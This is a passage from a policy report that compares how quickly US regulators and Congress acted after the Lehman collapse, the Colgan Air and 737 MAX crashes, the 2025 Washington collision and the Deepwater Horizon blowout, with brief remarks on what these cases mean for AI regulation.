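The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, after its investments in property and mortgages lost much of their value. The US government made emergency loans and issued emergency orders within days, and Congress created a rescue fund in under three weeks. The main reform, the Dodd–Frank Act, became law 674 days after Lehman's failure, and in 2026 regulators had still not written all the rules it required.

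Finance belongs in this comparison because large financial firms sell complex products, change them quickly and usually understand them better than regulators do. A few firms are so large that the failure of one can damage the rest. Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014) that firms also adapt to each new rule, so a rule that suits the market when regulators adopt it can soon become outdated.

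Unlike a train crash, the crisis had no single moment of failure. Lenders had made many home loans to people who could not repay them, banks had packaged the loans into securities, and the losses had been spreading since 2007. The government helped rescue another investment bank, Bear Stearns, in March 2008. Counting from that rescue would add six months to every lag given here. People were still arguing about what had gone wrong when Congress legislated.

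### Rescue within three weeks

On 16 September the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed large amounts of mortgage debt. It used a 1932 power to lend to firms other than banks in unusual emergencies. Over the following weeks it also supported money market funds and the market for commercial paper, the short-term debt many companies use to pay their bills. On 18 September the SEC issued an emergency order banning short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less) in about 800 financial companies. The ban lasted until 8 October.

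The rescue fund required legislation. The Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft on 20 September. The House of Representatives rejected a longer bill on 29 September, and share prices fell sharply. The House passed a revised version on 3 October, and President George W. Bush signed it the same day, 18 days after Lehman's failure. The law allowed the Treasury to spend up to $700 billion on troubled assets.

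Little of this response was regulation in the sense used for the other cases. The short-selling ban was a binding rule, and firms that took money from the fund had to accept some limits on executive pay, but the loans mainly kept companies in business. Chatham House, a London policy institute that draws lessons from the crisis for AI, attributes the speed of the response to concentrated authority and existing institutions.

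### Twenty-two months to a statute

Bush had four months left in office when Lehman failed. Barack Obama became president in January 2009 and dealt first with the recession. The law professor John Coffee points out in *The political economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that reform after the 1929 stock market crash also had to wait for a new president. Congress passed the first of the securities laws in 1933, after Franklin Roosevelt took office.

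The Treasury published its proposals on 17 June 2009, nine months after Lehman's failure. They included an agency to protect borrowers, stricter supervision of the largest financial firms, and a way to close those firms without a bailout or an ordinary bankruptcy. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed such an agency in 2007. But Congress had no complete bill ready, unlike for drugs in 1962 and oil spills in 1989. This may be one reason the Act took five months longer than the Oil Pollution Act.

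Bargaining in Congress took another year. The House passed its bill in December 2009, and the Senate passed a different one in May 2010. In between, Obama added a proposal from Paul Volcker, a former head of the Federal Reserve, to stop banks from speculating with their own money. Lobbyists won some changes, including an exemption for car dealers from the consumer agency. Congress placed the agency inside the Federal Reserve instead of making it fully separate. The reporter Robert Kaiser, whose book The New Republic reviewed in *A Wasted Crisis*, gives most of the credit for the law to Chris Dodd and Barney Frank, the two committee chairmen it is named after. Obama signed the law on 21 July 2010.

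Very few Republicans voted for the Act. Romano noted that earlier financial laws passed in response to crises had usually had broad support from both parties. She warned that control of Congress and the presidency could change before the agencies finished the rules, which could dramatically alter how they carried out the law.

### Hundreds of rules to write

The Act is 848 pages long, but much of it requires regulators to write rules. It called for 400 rules and 87 studies, by Romano's count. Regulators had missed 104 of their deadlines by the Act's first anniversary.

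The law firm Davis Polk kept a running count of the rules that Dodd–Frank required. The May 2012 figures below come from Inside Mortgage Finance's *Worth Noting*, and the others come from Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013), *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016) and 2017 update.

| Date | Time since enactment | Requirements met by final rules | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
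| May 2012 | 21 months | 108 of 398 | 27% |
| July 2013 | 3 years | 158 of 398 | 40% |
| July 2016 | 6 years | 274 of 390 | 70% |
| July 2017 | 7 years | 280 of 390 | 72% |

By Dodd–Frank's third anniversary, regulators had missed 172 of the 279 deadlines that had passed. The deadlines were a poor standard, because the rules that GAO studied in 2009 took just over four years on average, and Dodd–Frank required a few agencies to write hundreds at once. The tally also gives a minor disclosure rule the same weight as a major restriction on banks.

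The courts gave agencies another reason to be careful. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule, which the Act had authorised, that would have made it easier for shareholders to nominate company directors. The judges found the SEC's cost-benefit analysis inadequate, although the agency had worked on the idea for more than a decade.

The near standstill after July 2016 had more to do with politics. Regulators met only six more requirements in the year when Donald Trump replaced Obama, and the number without a proposed rule stayed at 80. Davis Polk decided that its usual anniversary report would be out of touch, and called the time an "odd period of rulemaking stasis".

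### The Volcker rule

The Volcker rule bars banks from proprietary trading, which means buying and selling securities for their own profit rather than for customers. It also restricts their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds. Banks may still trade to hedge their risks, to help companies sell new securities, or to act as market makers, who hold securities so that customers can buy and sell at any time. A bond purchase can look the same whether the bank is serving customers or betting on the price, and five agencies had to agree on how to tell the difference.

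| Date | Step | Time since Lehman's failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 July 2010 | Enactment | 22 months |
| 11 October 2011 | Proposed rule | 3 years 1 month |
| 10 December 2013 | Final rule | 5 years 3 months |
| 21 July 2015 | Banks must comply with the trading ban | 6 years 10 months |
| 21 July 2017 | Banks must leave most older funds | 8 years 10 months |
| 21 July 2022 | Latest possible date for illiquid older funds | 13 years 10 months |

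Congress had set a compliance deadline of July 2014. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2013), the Federal Reserve extended it by a year on the day the agencies issued the final rule. Banks would otherwise have had about seven months to adjust.

Banks had much more time to bring fund investments made before 2014 into compliance. The Federal Reserve (2014) extended the deadline to July 2016 and promised another extension to July 2017, arguing that forced sales could disrupt markets. The Act also allowed up to five further years for funds whose assets were hard to sell (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed Details Extensions of Volcker Deadline for Illiquid Funds*, 2016). As with the single-hulled tankers, the owners of existing assets had the longest to comply.

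Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, reports that many highly paid traders left banks for hedge funds, partly because they expected limits on their pay, which were never imposed.

### The pay rule

Many people blamed the crisis partly on bonuses, because a banker could collect one when a deal closed and keep it even if the investment later failed. Section 956 of the Act required six agencies to jointly issue regulations or guidelines against pay arrangements that encouraged inappropriate risks. They were due by 21 April 2011, nine months after enactment.

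The agencies published a proposal a week before that date but never adopted it. It would have let each large bank's board decide which employees, apart from senior executives, could cause a serious loss and should therefore face limits on their pay. Coffee thought this was an extreme concession because a bank had an obvious reason to name very few people. A new proposal in 2016, which the agencies also did not adopt, was stricter in some respects. It would have made senior executives at the largest institutions wait four years for 60 percent of their incentive pay.

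Interest in the rule revived after three sizeable banks failed in early 2023, one of which paid bonuses on the day it failed. Four of the six agencies backed another proposal in 2024, but the SEC and the Federal Reserve did not. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the four, withdrew the proposal in March 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). In September 2025, *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025), a post on an executive-pay blog, noted that the SEC had moved the rule to its long-term agenda.

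GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2025) recommended that all six agencies finish the rule, which is now more than fifteen years overdue, and all six agreed. In December 2025 the SEC told GAO that it could not act alone and that it considered the recommendation closed. The other five reported no progress in February and March 2026, though two said they remained committed to the work.

One reason for the delay in the pay limits is that any of the six agencies could block them. GAO found that the agencies' leaders disagreed about whether to set general principles or specific limits. The delay also did not hurt the banks, because no pay limits could exist until the agencies wrote them. By contrast, the Volcker ban would have applied to banks even without a finished rule, so they needed the details.

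It is unclear how much difference a pay rule would have made in 2023. GAO found that incentives made up a median of 86 percent of executive pay at the failed banks and 83 percent at similar banks that survived. This small gap makes pay a weak explanation for why those banks failed, though incentives could still have encouraged risk-taking in both groups.

### The 2018 rollback

In May 2018 Congress passed a law that loosened Dodd–Frank. The 2010 Act had automatically applied its stricter supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The new law raised that threshold in stages to $250 billion. This released about two dozen banks, although the Federal Reserve could still apply the stricter standards to those above $100 billion. The law also exempted most banks with less than $10 billion from the Volcker rule. Some Democrats voted for it, and Coffee, a critic of the rollback, agreed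 that $50 billion had probably been too low.

Coffee thought $250 billion might be too high, citing Countrywide, the largest lender of risky mortgages before the crisis, which would have fallen between the two levels. The 2023 bank failures strengthened this argument, since the best known of the failed banks, Silicon Valley Bank, had about $209 billion in assets. Stricter supervision might still have missed that bank's main problem, which was that it lost money when interest rates rose, because the Federal Reserve's test scenarios had mostly assumed low rates in a crisis.

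Regulators use those scenarios in stress tests to estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. Coffee suggested that stress testing may have been the most useful part of the Act. The Federal Reserve is now changing the tests too. In September 2026 its board voted 6–1 to average each bank's results over two years and to ask for public comment on the scenarios and models every year (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

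### Should crisis laws expire?

Romano thinks laws like Dodd–Frank are likely to be bad because Congress writes them when voters and the press are demanding action but nobody yet understands what happened. Legislators who want to keep their seats have to act, so they turn to proposals that advocates already have, often designed for other problems. The resulting law is hard to correct because repeal needs both chambers and the president. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* calls this pattern an "Iron Law". One of Romano's examples is that Dodd–Frank did not reform Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies at the centre of the crisis.

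Romano argues that more expertise would not solve the problem. Central bankers had spent years negotiating international rules on bank capital, under much less public pressure than Congress faced. Those rules favoured mortgage securities and so encouraged banks around the world to hold the same assets that later collapsed.

Romano therefore wants financial laws passed in a crisis to expire after five or six years unless Congress renews them. A panel of independent experts would first judge the law against criteria written into it, such as whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses had to pay more for credit. The panel's recommendation would go to a vote even if the responsible committees did nothing. Romano also wants regulators to have more freedom to grant waivers and try different approaches, so the panel would have results to compare.

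Coffee accepts that crisis laws have flaws but thinks the alternative is usually no reform at all. In ordinary times, a small, well-funded industry can outlobby millions of investors and depositors, who each have little at stake and are hard to organise. A crisis makes it worthwhile for a politician to take up their cause. Once public anger fades, the industry regains its advantage, and agencies weaken the rules or never finish them. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". An expiry date on a crisis law would force its supporters to win the argument again after most voters had stopped paying attention.

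Romano replies that labour unions, public pension funds and lawyers who sue companies also lobby all the time, and that businesses often disagree with each other. If industry does dominate the agencies, it should find a public review in Congress harder to control than private meetings with regulators. Romano also sees a contradiction between Coffee's claims that agencies correct bad rules and that they give in to industry. But lobbying could have both effects, because companies will attack any expensive rule, whether or not it is useful.

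The history of Dodd–Frank supports parts of both arguments. The pay rule closely fits Coffee's account, and the $50 billion threshold fits Romano's, because Congress took almost eight years to change a number that few people still defended. But a review after six years would have come too early for much of the Act. Regulators still had 30 percent of the required rules to finish by then, and the Volcker trading ban had applied for only one year.

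Coffee and Romano also both assume that Congress passes major financial laws only after crises, which may be only partly true. Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, tested this assumption by ranking laws by how often they were cited, much as a search engine ranks web pages. The link between crises and major laws was strong for securities laws but much weaker for banking laws. Ohlrogge concludes that banking reformers should not wait for the next crisis.

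## Airline rules after Colgan Air 3407 and the 737 MAX crashes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses every American airline, airliner and airline pilot, so it can act within days of an accident, much as the NRC can with reactors. After Colgan Air 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, Congress also gave the FAA a list of new rules to write. The FAA published the rule on pilot rest less than three years after the crash, but took more than twelve years to publish the rule on pilots' employment records. Because the accident, statute and agency were the same, the difference has to come from the rules themselves and from how Congress worded its instructions.

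### The Buffalo crash

On the night of 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407, a turboprop from Newark, slowed too much on its approach to Buffalo. A stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn that the wings were about to lose lift, or stall. The captain pulled back when he should have pushed forward, according to AVweb's *NTSB Concludes Pilot's Actions Caused Colgan Crash*. The plane stalled and fell on a house, killing all 49 people aboard and one person on the ground.

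The NTSB named the captain's response as the probable cause. It also faulted the crew for not watching their airspeed and for breaking the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation at critical stages of a flight. It faulted Colgan for inadequate procedures for choosing a safe speed in icy conditions.

The captain of Colgan Air 3407 had failed flight tests in 1991 and 2002 and a proficiency check at Colgan in 2007, and he had needed extra training three times as a first officer there. According to Plane & Pilot's *Analyzing Pilot Performance*, the NTSB thought that Colgan should have identified him for remedial training and that it had not prepared either pilot for an unexpected stall.

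NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022) states that fatigue probably impaired both pilots but that investigators could not determine how much it contributed to the crash. The captain had logged in to the airline's scheduling system at 3:10 on the morning of the crash, and the first officer had travelled to Newark on an overnight flight, according to the trade publication AIN (2010). Deborah Hersman, who chaired the board, wanted to list fatigue as a contributing factor, but the board was split.

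### The statute and its deadlines

The FAA started work before Congress did. In June 2009 it announced ten initiatives on pilot training and performance, and brought together pilots, airlines and scientists to advise on fatigue. President Obama signed the *Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010* on 1 August 2010, 535 days after the Colgan crash. That was about three weeks longer than the Oil Pollution Act took after the Exxon Valdez spill.

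The last steps were very quick. The taxes that fund the aviation system were about to expire, and the bill extending them for two months also contained the safety provisions. The House passed the bill on 29 July and the Senate on 30 July.

The table compares five of the rules with the deadlines Congress set. For rules with several compliance dates, it gives the main one, except for the pilot records rule, where it gives the last.

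| Rule | Deadline for final rule | Final rule | Delay | Compliance date | Crash to compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot rest | 1 August 2011 | 4 January 2012 | 5 months | 4 January 2014 | 4 years 11 months |
| First-officer qualifications | 1 August 2012 | 15 July 2013 | 11 months | 1 August 2013 | 4 years 6 months |
| Crew training | 1 October 2011 | 12 November 2013 | 2 years 1 month | 12 March 2019 | 10 years 1 month |
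| Safety management | 1 August 2012 | 8 January 2015 | 2 years 5 months | 9 March 2018 | 9 years 1 month |
| Pilot records database | 30 April 2017, set in 2016 | 10 June 2021 | 4 years 1 month | 9 September 2024 | 15 years 7 months |

The FAA missed all of these deadlines. It also finished the rules in an order that had little to do with the causes of the crash. The rest rule came first, although the NTSB could not determine how much fatigue had contributed. The best-known part of the first-officer rule was a minimum of 1,500 flight hours, which both pilots of flight 3407 exceeded; the captain had 3,379 hours and the first officer had 2,244. Stall training and the captain's record of failed tests were much more directly connected to the accident, but the rules on those came later.

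### Pilot rest and the cargo exemption

The FAA was able to publish a proposal for the rest rule on 14 September 2010, six weeks after the Act and well within the 180 days Congress had allowed, because the advisory committee on fatigue had already reported in September 2009. The NTSB had issued its first recommendations on fatigue in aviation in 1972, and the FAA had last changed the limits in 1985.

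Under the old rules, a pilot could work up to 16 hours a day at any time of day or night. Airlines had to provide nine hours of rest but regularly cut it short, and pilots spent some of it travelling to hotels. The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012) limits a pilot's working day according to when it starts and how many flights it includes, because people are less alert at night and takeoffs and landings are the most demanding parts of a flight. Pilots must have ten hours off before a flying duty, including a chance to sleep for eight, and 30 consecutive hours off each week instead of 24.

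The proposal drew more than 8,000 comments. The FAA refused to extend the 60-day comment period, which helped keep the rule close to schedule, but it made several concessions. It dropped a requirement that airlines judge for themselves whether each pilot was fit to fly, and most of a requirement that actual working hours match the published schedule. It also exempted cargo airlines, which may choose to follow the new limits.

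The FAA exempted cargo airlines because of its cost-benefit analysis. For passenger airlines, it estimated costs of $390 million and benefits of between $376 million and $716 million. Including cargo airlines would have cost another $306 million, while preventing one fatal cargo crash would have been worth at most $33 million, mainly because so few people are aboard a cargo plane. The cargo airlines had made a similar argument in their comments, saying that a crash would mostly destroy property. They also said that they flew at all hours, often to remote places, and had already spent millions on rooms where crews could sleep while workers sorted the freight.

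Pilots' unions and the NTSB replied that cargo pilots get as tired as other pilots. Werfelman (2012) reported in *Regulating Rest* that Hersman called the rule a "huge improvement" but was disappointed that it left out cargo pilots.

The Independent Pilots Association, a cargo pilots' union, sued the FAA in December 2011. While preparing its defence, the FAA found errors in its estimates for cargo airlines and asked the court to pause the case while it redid them. The new analysis strengthened the case for exempting cargo airlines. The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2014) put the cost of including them at about $452 million and the benefit at $3 million to $10 million.

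The unions also argued that the FAA was not allowed to consider costs. Congress had told the agency to base the rule on "the best available scientific information" and to consider twelve specific subjects, none of which was cost. The FAA replied that a thirteenth item on the list let it consider any other matters it found appropriate. A federal appeals court rejected the unions' challenge in 2016.

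Both sides had a point. Pilots get just as tired flying cargo as flying passengers, but counting the lives a rule would save will always favour passenger flights. The exemption probably also saved time, since the FAA would otherwise have had to defend a much more expensive rule against the cargo companies.

### A requirement that applied without a rule

Before 2013, an airline captain needed an airline transport pilot certificate, which requires 1,500 hours of flying, but a first officer could start with 250 hours. The 2010 Act required every airline pilot to hold the higher certificate within three years, "even if the Administrator fails to meet a deadline". Congress had likewise written the retirement ages for single-hulled tankers into the Oil Pollution Act.

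Airlines disliked the 1,500-hour minimum and argued that the kind of flying a pilot had done mattered more than the number of hours. But a delay in the FAA's rule would have hurt them, as delay would have hurt banks under the Volcker ban. The Act let the FAA count some academic courses towards the 1,500 hours, and first officers could get that credit only if the FAA wrote a rule.

Even so, the FAA published its proposal 13 months late, in February 2012. In January 2013, the DOT Office of Inspector General's audit *FAA and Industry Are Advancing the Airline Safety Act, but Challenges Remain* warned that the stricter requirement might take effect before the FAA had finished its rule. The auditors visited two regional airlines where more than three quarters of the first officers lacked the certificate, and neither airline had a plan to deal with this.

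The FAA published the rule on 15 July 2013, about two weeks before the requirement took effect, and used the good-cause exception to make the rule effective the same day. The rule let former military pilots qualify as first officers with 750 flight hours, and graduates with a bachelor's degree in aviation with 1,000.

Requiring first officers to hold an airline transport pilot certificate would almost certainly have failed the cost-benefit test that kept cargo airlines out of the rest rule. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) estimated that the requirement would cost $6.4 billion and listed its benefit as "No Identifiable Accident Benefits". Academic credits, which let some pilots qualify with fewer flight hours, reduced the cost by $2.3 billion. The FAA attributed the remaining cost to Congress, since the statute would impose the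 requirement even without an FAA rule. The agency expected $577 million in benefits from the training it had added on its own initiative, at a cost of $313 million.

A provision that takes effect automatically is a good way to get compliance on time, but nobody has to show beforehand that it is worth the money. Supporters of the 1,500-hour minimum can argue that accident records are a poor measure of the value of experience, because they don't include the crashes that better pilots avoided.

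### Training and safety management

The FAA had proposed new training rules on 12 January 2009, a month before the Buffalo crash. The proposal would have required airline crews to rehearse realistic emergencies together in flight simulators. Congress gave the FAA 14 months to finish that rule and three years to require stall-recovery training and extra help for pilots who performed badly.

An agency with a published proposal should have been able to meet a 14-month deadline. The Inspector General's audit attributed most of the delay to "significant industry opposition." The final rule, issued in November 2013, also covered stalls and remedial training. It gave airlines more than five years to comply with the main requirements, partly because many simulators couldn't yet reproduce a full stall realistically. Airlines therefore did not have to meet the rule that dealt most directly with the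 captain's mistake until ten years after the crash.

A safety management system is a company's process for finding hazards in its daily operations and dealing with them before they cause an accident. In November 2010, only days after Congress's 90-day deadline, the FAA proposed requiring one at every airline, but the final rule took another four years. Small airlines feared that a system designed for large ones would be too expensive. Airlines and the NTSB worried that lawyers could obtain the safety data for lawsuits, which might discourage employees from reporting problems.

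The delay probably did less harm here than elsewhere, because 80 of the 84 airlines were taking part in a voluntary trial by the time of the audit. But large companies tended to join voluntary programmes first. All of the 24 largest airlines had a system for employees to report safety problems, compared with 17 of the 41 smallest.

Another rule, on mentoring and leadership training for pilots, was due in August 2013. The FAA published it in February 2020.

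### The pilot records database

Airlines have had to check a new pilot's record with former employers since 1997. Congress required this after a series of crashes between 1987 and 1994 in which airlines had not looked into the backgrounds of pilots with poor records. But the system ran on paper forms, and airlines did not have to ask the FAA about failed flight tests. In 2005, four years before the Colgan Air crash, the NTSB recommended requiring them to do so.

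The 2010 Act ordered the FAA to replace the forms with an electronic database. It required the agency to "begin to establish" the database within 90 days but set no date for finishing the regulations. In July 2016 Congress set a deadline of 30 April 2017 for the database, which the FAA missed. The agency moved its own records online, but airlines did not have to use them.

Some of the work on the database was difficult. The audit mentioned old records in many formats, the switch from the existing system, and driving records held by the states. The FAA also had to protect pilots' privacy. Cost is a weak explanation for the delay, because the agency put the net cost at about $67 million over ten years in present value, far less than that of the first-officer requirement. The database requirement had no fallback that would take effect if the FAA did nothing. Airlines could keep using the paper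 system, and no company faced a stricter rule.

In February 2019 an Atlas Air cargo plane crashed in Trinity Bay, Texas, killing the three people aboard. The NTSB found that the first officer had reacted wrongly after someone accidentally switched on an automatic climb mode. The FAA's *Pilot Records Database* (2021) acknowledges that the NTSB listed the lack of a pilot records database as a contributing factor. The FAA published its proposal for the database thirteen months after the crash.

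The final rule followed in June 2021, after about 800 comments. It allows companies that run their own planes to keep most training records until an airline asks for them. The National Business Aviation Association, which represents such companies, told its members that they had succeeded in "driving back some of the most onerous aspects of the rule" (NBAA, 2021). Airlines had to start checking the FAA's records in the database in December 2021 and other employers' records in June 2022. They had until 9 September 2024 to upload their oldest files, and the paper system ended the same day (AIN, *The Double-edged Sword of the Pilot Records Database*, 2024).

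### The 737 MAX and the first directive

When a design fault makes an aircraft unsafe, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive without a new statute or general rule. The directive is a binding order that tells owners of a particular model to inspect it, repair it or operate it differently. Nobody may legally fly a plane that does not comply. The FAA usually asks for comments first, but in an emergency it can send the directive straight to the owners.

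Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. The software, which the pilots' manuals did not mention, relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. If that sensor failed, the software could keep pushing down the nose of a plane that was flying normally.

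Lion Air flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor reading had caused the plane's MCAS software to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later, on 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive giving airlines three days to add instructions to the flight manual on how to recognise the problem and cut power to the motor that moved the tail. The directive did not mention MCAS or change the software, and the planes kept flying.

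On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the Lion Air crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa and killed 157 people. The crew cut power to the motor, but they couldn't move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying. They turned the power back on, and the software pushed the nose down again.

China grounded the plane the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA at first said it had no basis for doing the same, but on 13 March it issued an emergency order grounding the plane, citing satellite data and wreckage that suggested a link between the two crashes.

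### Why the planes kept flying

In early December 2018, about four weeks after the directive, FAA engineers estimated that leaving the software unchanged would lead to about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. A House committee published the estimate a year later. According to the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, the estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds.

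The case for grounding the plane was weaker than the estimate of fifteen crashes suggests, because the estimate covered some 4,800 aircraft over several decades, and fewer than 400 were flying by March 2019. If the risk had been the same for every plane in every year, the chance of another fatal crash in the four months after the directive would have been only about 1 percent. Boeing was already working on new software, so the FAA could treat the manual change as a stopgap.

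There were good reasons to doubt such a low figure. The first crash had come within 18 months of the plane entering service, when even fewer of them were flying. One crash is weak evidence of a rate, but it suggested a risk far above the estimate. The estimate also depended heavily on how well pilots would cope with several alarms at once, which neither Boeing nor the FAA had tested properly. Grounding the fleet would have been expensive, but the software needed repair either way.

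The FAA acted faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, and the agency grounded about 170 similar planes the next day.

### Return to service and the certification law

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash. It lifted the order 616 days later, on 18 November 2020, once it had decided what changes would make the planes safe. A new directive required airlines to install software that compares both sensors and activates only once for each event, reroute some wiring, and test each aircraft before it carried passengers. The FAA had published a draft of the directive for public comment in August.

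Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act as part of a large spending bill, and President Trump signed it on 27 December 2020. That was 790 days after the Lion Air crash and 658 days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, longer in both cases than the 2010 Act took. The 2020 Act required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS. It also gave the agency more control over the Boeing employees who carry out safety checks on its behalf.

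The FAA finished one of the law's main rules in April 2024, more than five years after the Lion Air crash. The rule requires large aircraft manufacturers to have safety management systems like those of the airlines. In August 2024 the agency issued a related rule on how manufacturers must analyse the ways a system could fail, drawing on recommendations an industry committee had made in the early 2000s.

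The law also automatically barred the FAA from approving any new airliner after 27 December 2022 unless it had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. The FAA had not yet approved Boeing's 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10, which lacked such a system. Shortly before the deadline, Congress lifted the ban for these planes on condition that Boeing add other safety features to the MAX fleet. Congress had let the first-officer requirement take effect on schedule, but it changed this deadline, which threatened one large manufacturer with serious losses.

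### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided as the jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport two days later. In March 2025 it permanently closed the section of helicopter route where the collision happened, after the NTSB urged it to keep helicopters away from landing planes.

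Legislation has taken much longer. The main bill, the ROTOR Act, concerns ADS-B, which aircraft use to broadcast their position. Most aircraft in busy airspace already have to broadcast, but airliners don't have to carry equipment that receives the broadcasts and shows pilots the traffic around them. The NTSB had recommended such equipment since 2008. Military aircraft could fly without broadcasting, as the Army helicopter did that night.

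The Senate passed a version of the bill in December 2025, but the House did not accept it. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported on 18 November that the two chambers had agreed on the receiving equipment but were still negotiating over military aircraft. The armed services and transport committees of both chambers had to agree, and all four reached a final deal on 7 December, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026).

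That was 677 days after the collision, about five months longer than the Colgan law took, and Congress had not yet voted on the final text. The bill would equip military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace with systems that help pilots locate nearby traffic, according to Scripps News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms to prevent another DC* (2026). It would also require reviews of helicopter routes. Walsh (2026) reported in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* that the deadline for the receiving equipment would be 2031. That is about six years after the collision and more than twenty years after the NTSB first recommended the equipment.

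## Emergency orders compared with lasting law

After the 2025 collision near Washington, the FAA restricted helicopter flights within two days, while Congress had still not passed a law almost two years later. The FAA could move quickly because an earlier Congress had given it emergency powers. But emergency orders are easier to undo than statutes. Some expire after a few months, courts have blocked others, and an agency can usually withdraw its own order.

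### Four kinds of emergency power

US safety regulators mostly rely on four legal powers when they need to act at once.

| Power | Who may use it | Finding required | Duration | Court review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspending a licence, lease or permit | The agency that grants it, such as the Interior Department for offshore drilling | For drilling, a threat of serious, irreparable or immediate harm, or a need to install safety equipment | Temporary, for a period the agency sets | Whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious" |
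| Imminent-hazard order | Agencies named in particular statutes, such as the Federal Railroad Administration | For railroads, an emergency hazard of death, injury or significant harm to the environment | Until the agency lifts it, but a challenge can end it after 30 days unless the agency confirms that the emergency continues | A hearing at the agency, then the courts |
| Rule without prior comment | Any agency that can already make rules on the subject | "Good cause" to skip the comment stage | Until the agency replaces or repeals it | Whether the agency really had good cause, and whether the rule is lawful |
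| Emergency temporary standard | OSHA | "Grave danger" to workers, and a standard is necessary to protect them | Six months, by which time OSHA must issue a permanent standard | Whether substantial evidence supports it |

The power to suspend licences is useful only where companies need a licence to operate. Nuclear plant operators had reason to follow the NRC's bulletins after Three Mile Island because the NRC could suspend their licences. The Interior Department can similarly stop offshore drilling because it leases the seabed and approves each well.

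An imminent-hazard order can also apply to companies that need no licence. The FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX was an order of this general kind. The 1962 drug law contains a similar power, which the government first used in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin. Canada's transport minister can issue a directive to railways if, in the minister's opinion, there is an "immediate threat" to safe operations.

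### Deepwater Horizon: two moratoria

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico, and oil leaked from the well for almost three months. President Obama gave Interior Secretary Ken Salazar 30 days to recommend safety measures. On 28 May, 38 days after the explosion, Salazar ordered a six-month moratorium on drilling new wells in water deeper than 500 feet. The order stopped work on 33 wells and froze applications for others.

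Companies that supplied ships and services to the rigs sued on 7 June. Martin Feldman, a federal trial judge in Louisiana, blocked the moratorium on 22 June in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010). Feldman accepted that Interior could suspend drilling to prevent serious harm, but thought it had not explained why one rig's failure made all the others dangerous. The department's safety report discussed the added risks of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water, yet the order applied from 500 feet. Interior also had not considered suspending rigs individually until they met new safety requirements. Feldman faulted Interior for citing seven engineering experts as reviewers of its recommendations when five of them had never agreed to a blanket moratorium.

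Critics thought the judge had asked too much. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) argued that the ruling ignored both the emergency and Congress's explicit intent that drilling stop when necessary to protect the environment. Interior also had some evidence of a wider problem. In one study, the blades meant to cut the drill pipe and seal a leaking well had failed on three of six rigs. A fault shared by many rigs is a good reason to stop all of them, but Interior needed to make that argument in its order. Governments using the proposed powers to shut down AI systems would face a similar choice between stopping one company and stopping an industry.

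The injunction probably led to little new drilling. Salazar announced the same day that a new order would follow, and an industry lawyer who met officials six days later took the announcement as a signal not to spend money on restarting. On 12 July Interior replaced the moratorium with another of the same scope, with fuller reasons and more evidence. Feldman later held the department in contempt and approved about $530,000 in legal fees and costs. A federal appeals court reversed the contempt finding in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Judge Southwick, 2013) because the injunction had barred Interior from enforcing the first moratorium but not from issuing a second. Salazar lifted the second moratorium on 12 October 2010, a few weeks early.

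### Deepwater Horizon: from interim rule to well-control rule

The moratorium stopped new wells but did not make later ones safer. Interior addressed their safety in a rule published on 14 October 2010, 177 days after the explosion. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010) took effect the same day, and the public could comment for 60 days afterwards. The bureau claimed good cause for taking comments afterwards, arguing that waiting would increase the risk of another blowout. It added that the problems were unlikely to be unique to one rig, since a few manufacturers made most of the safety equipment to similar designs.

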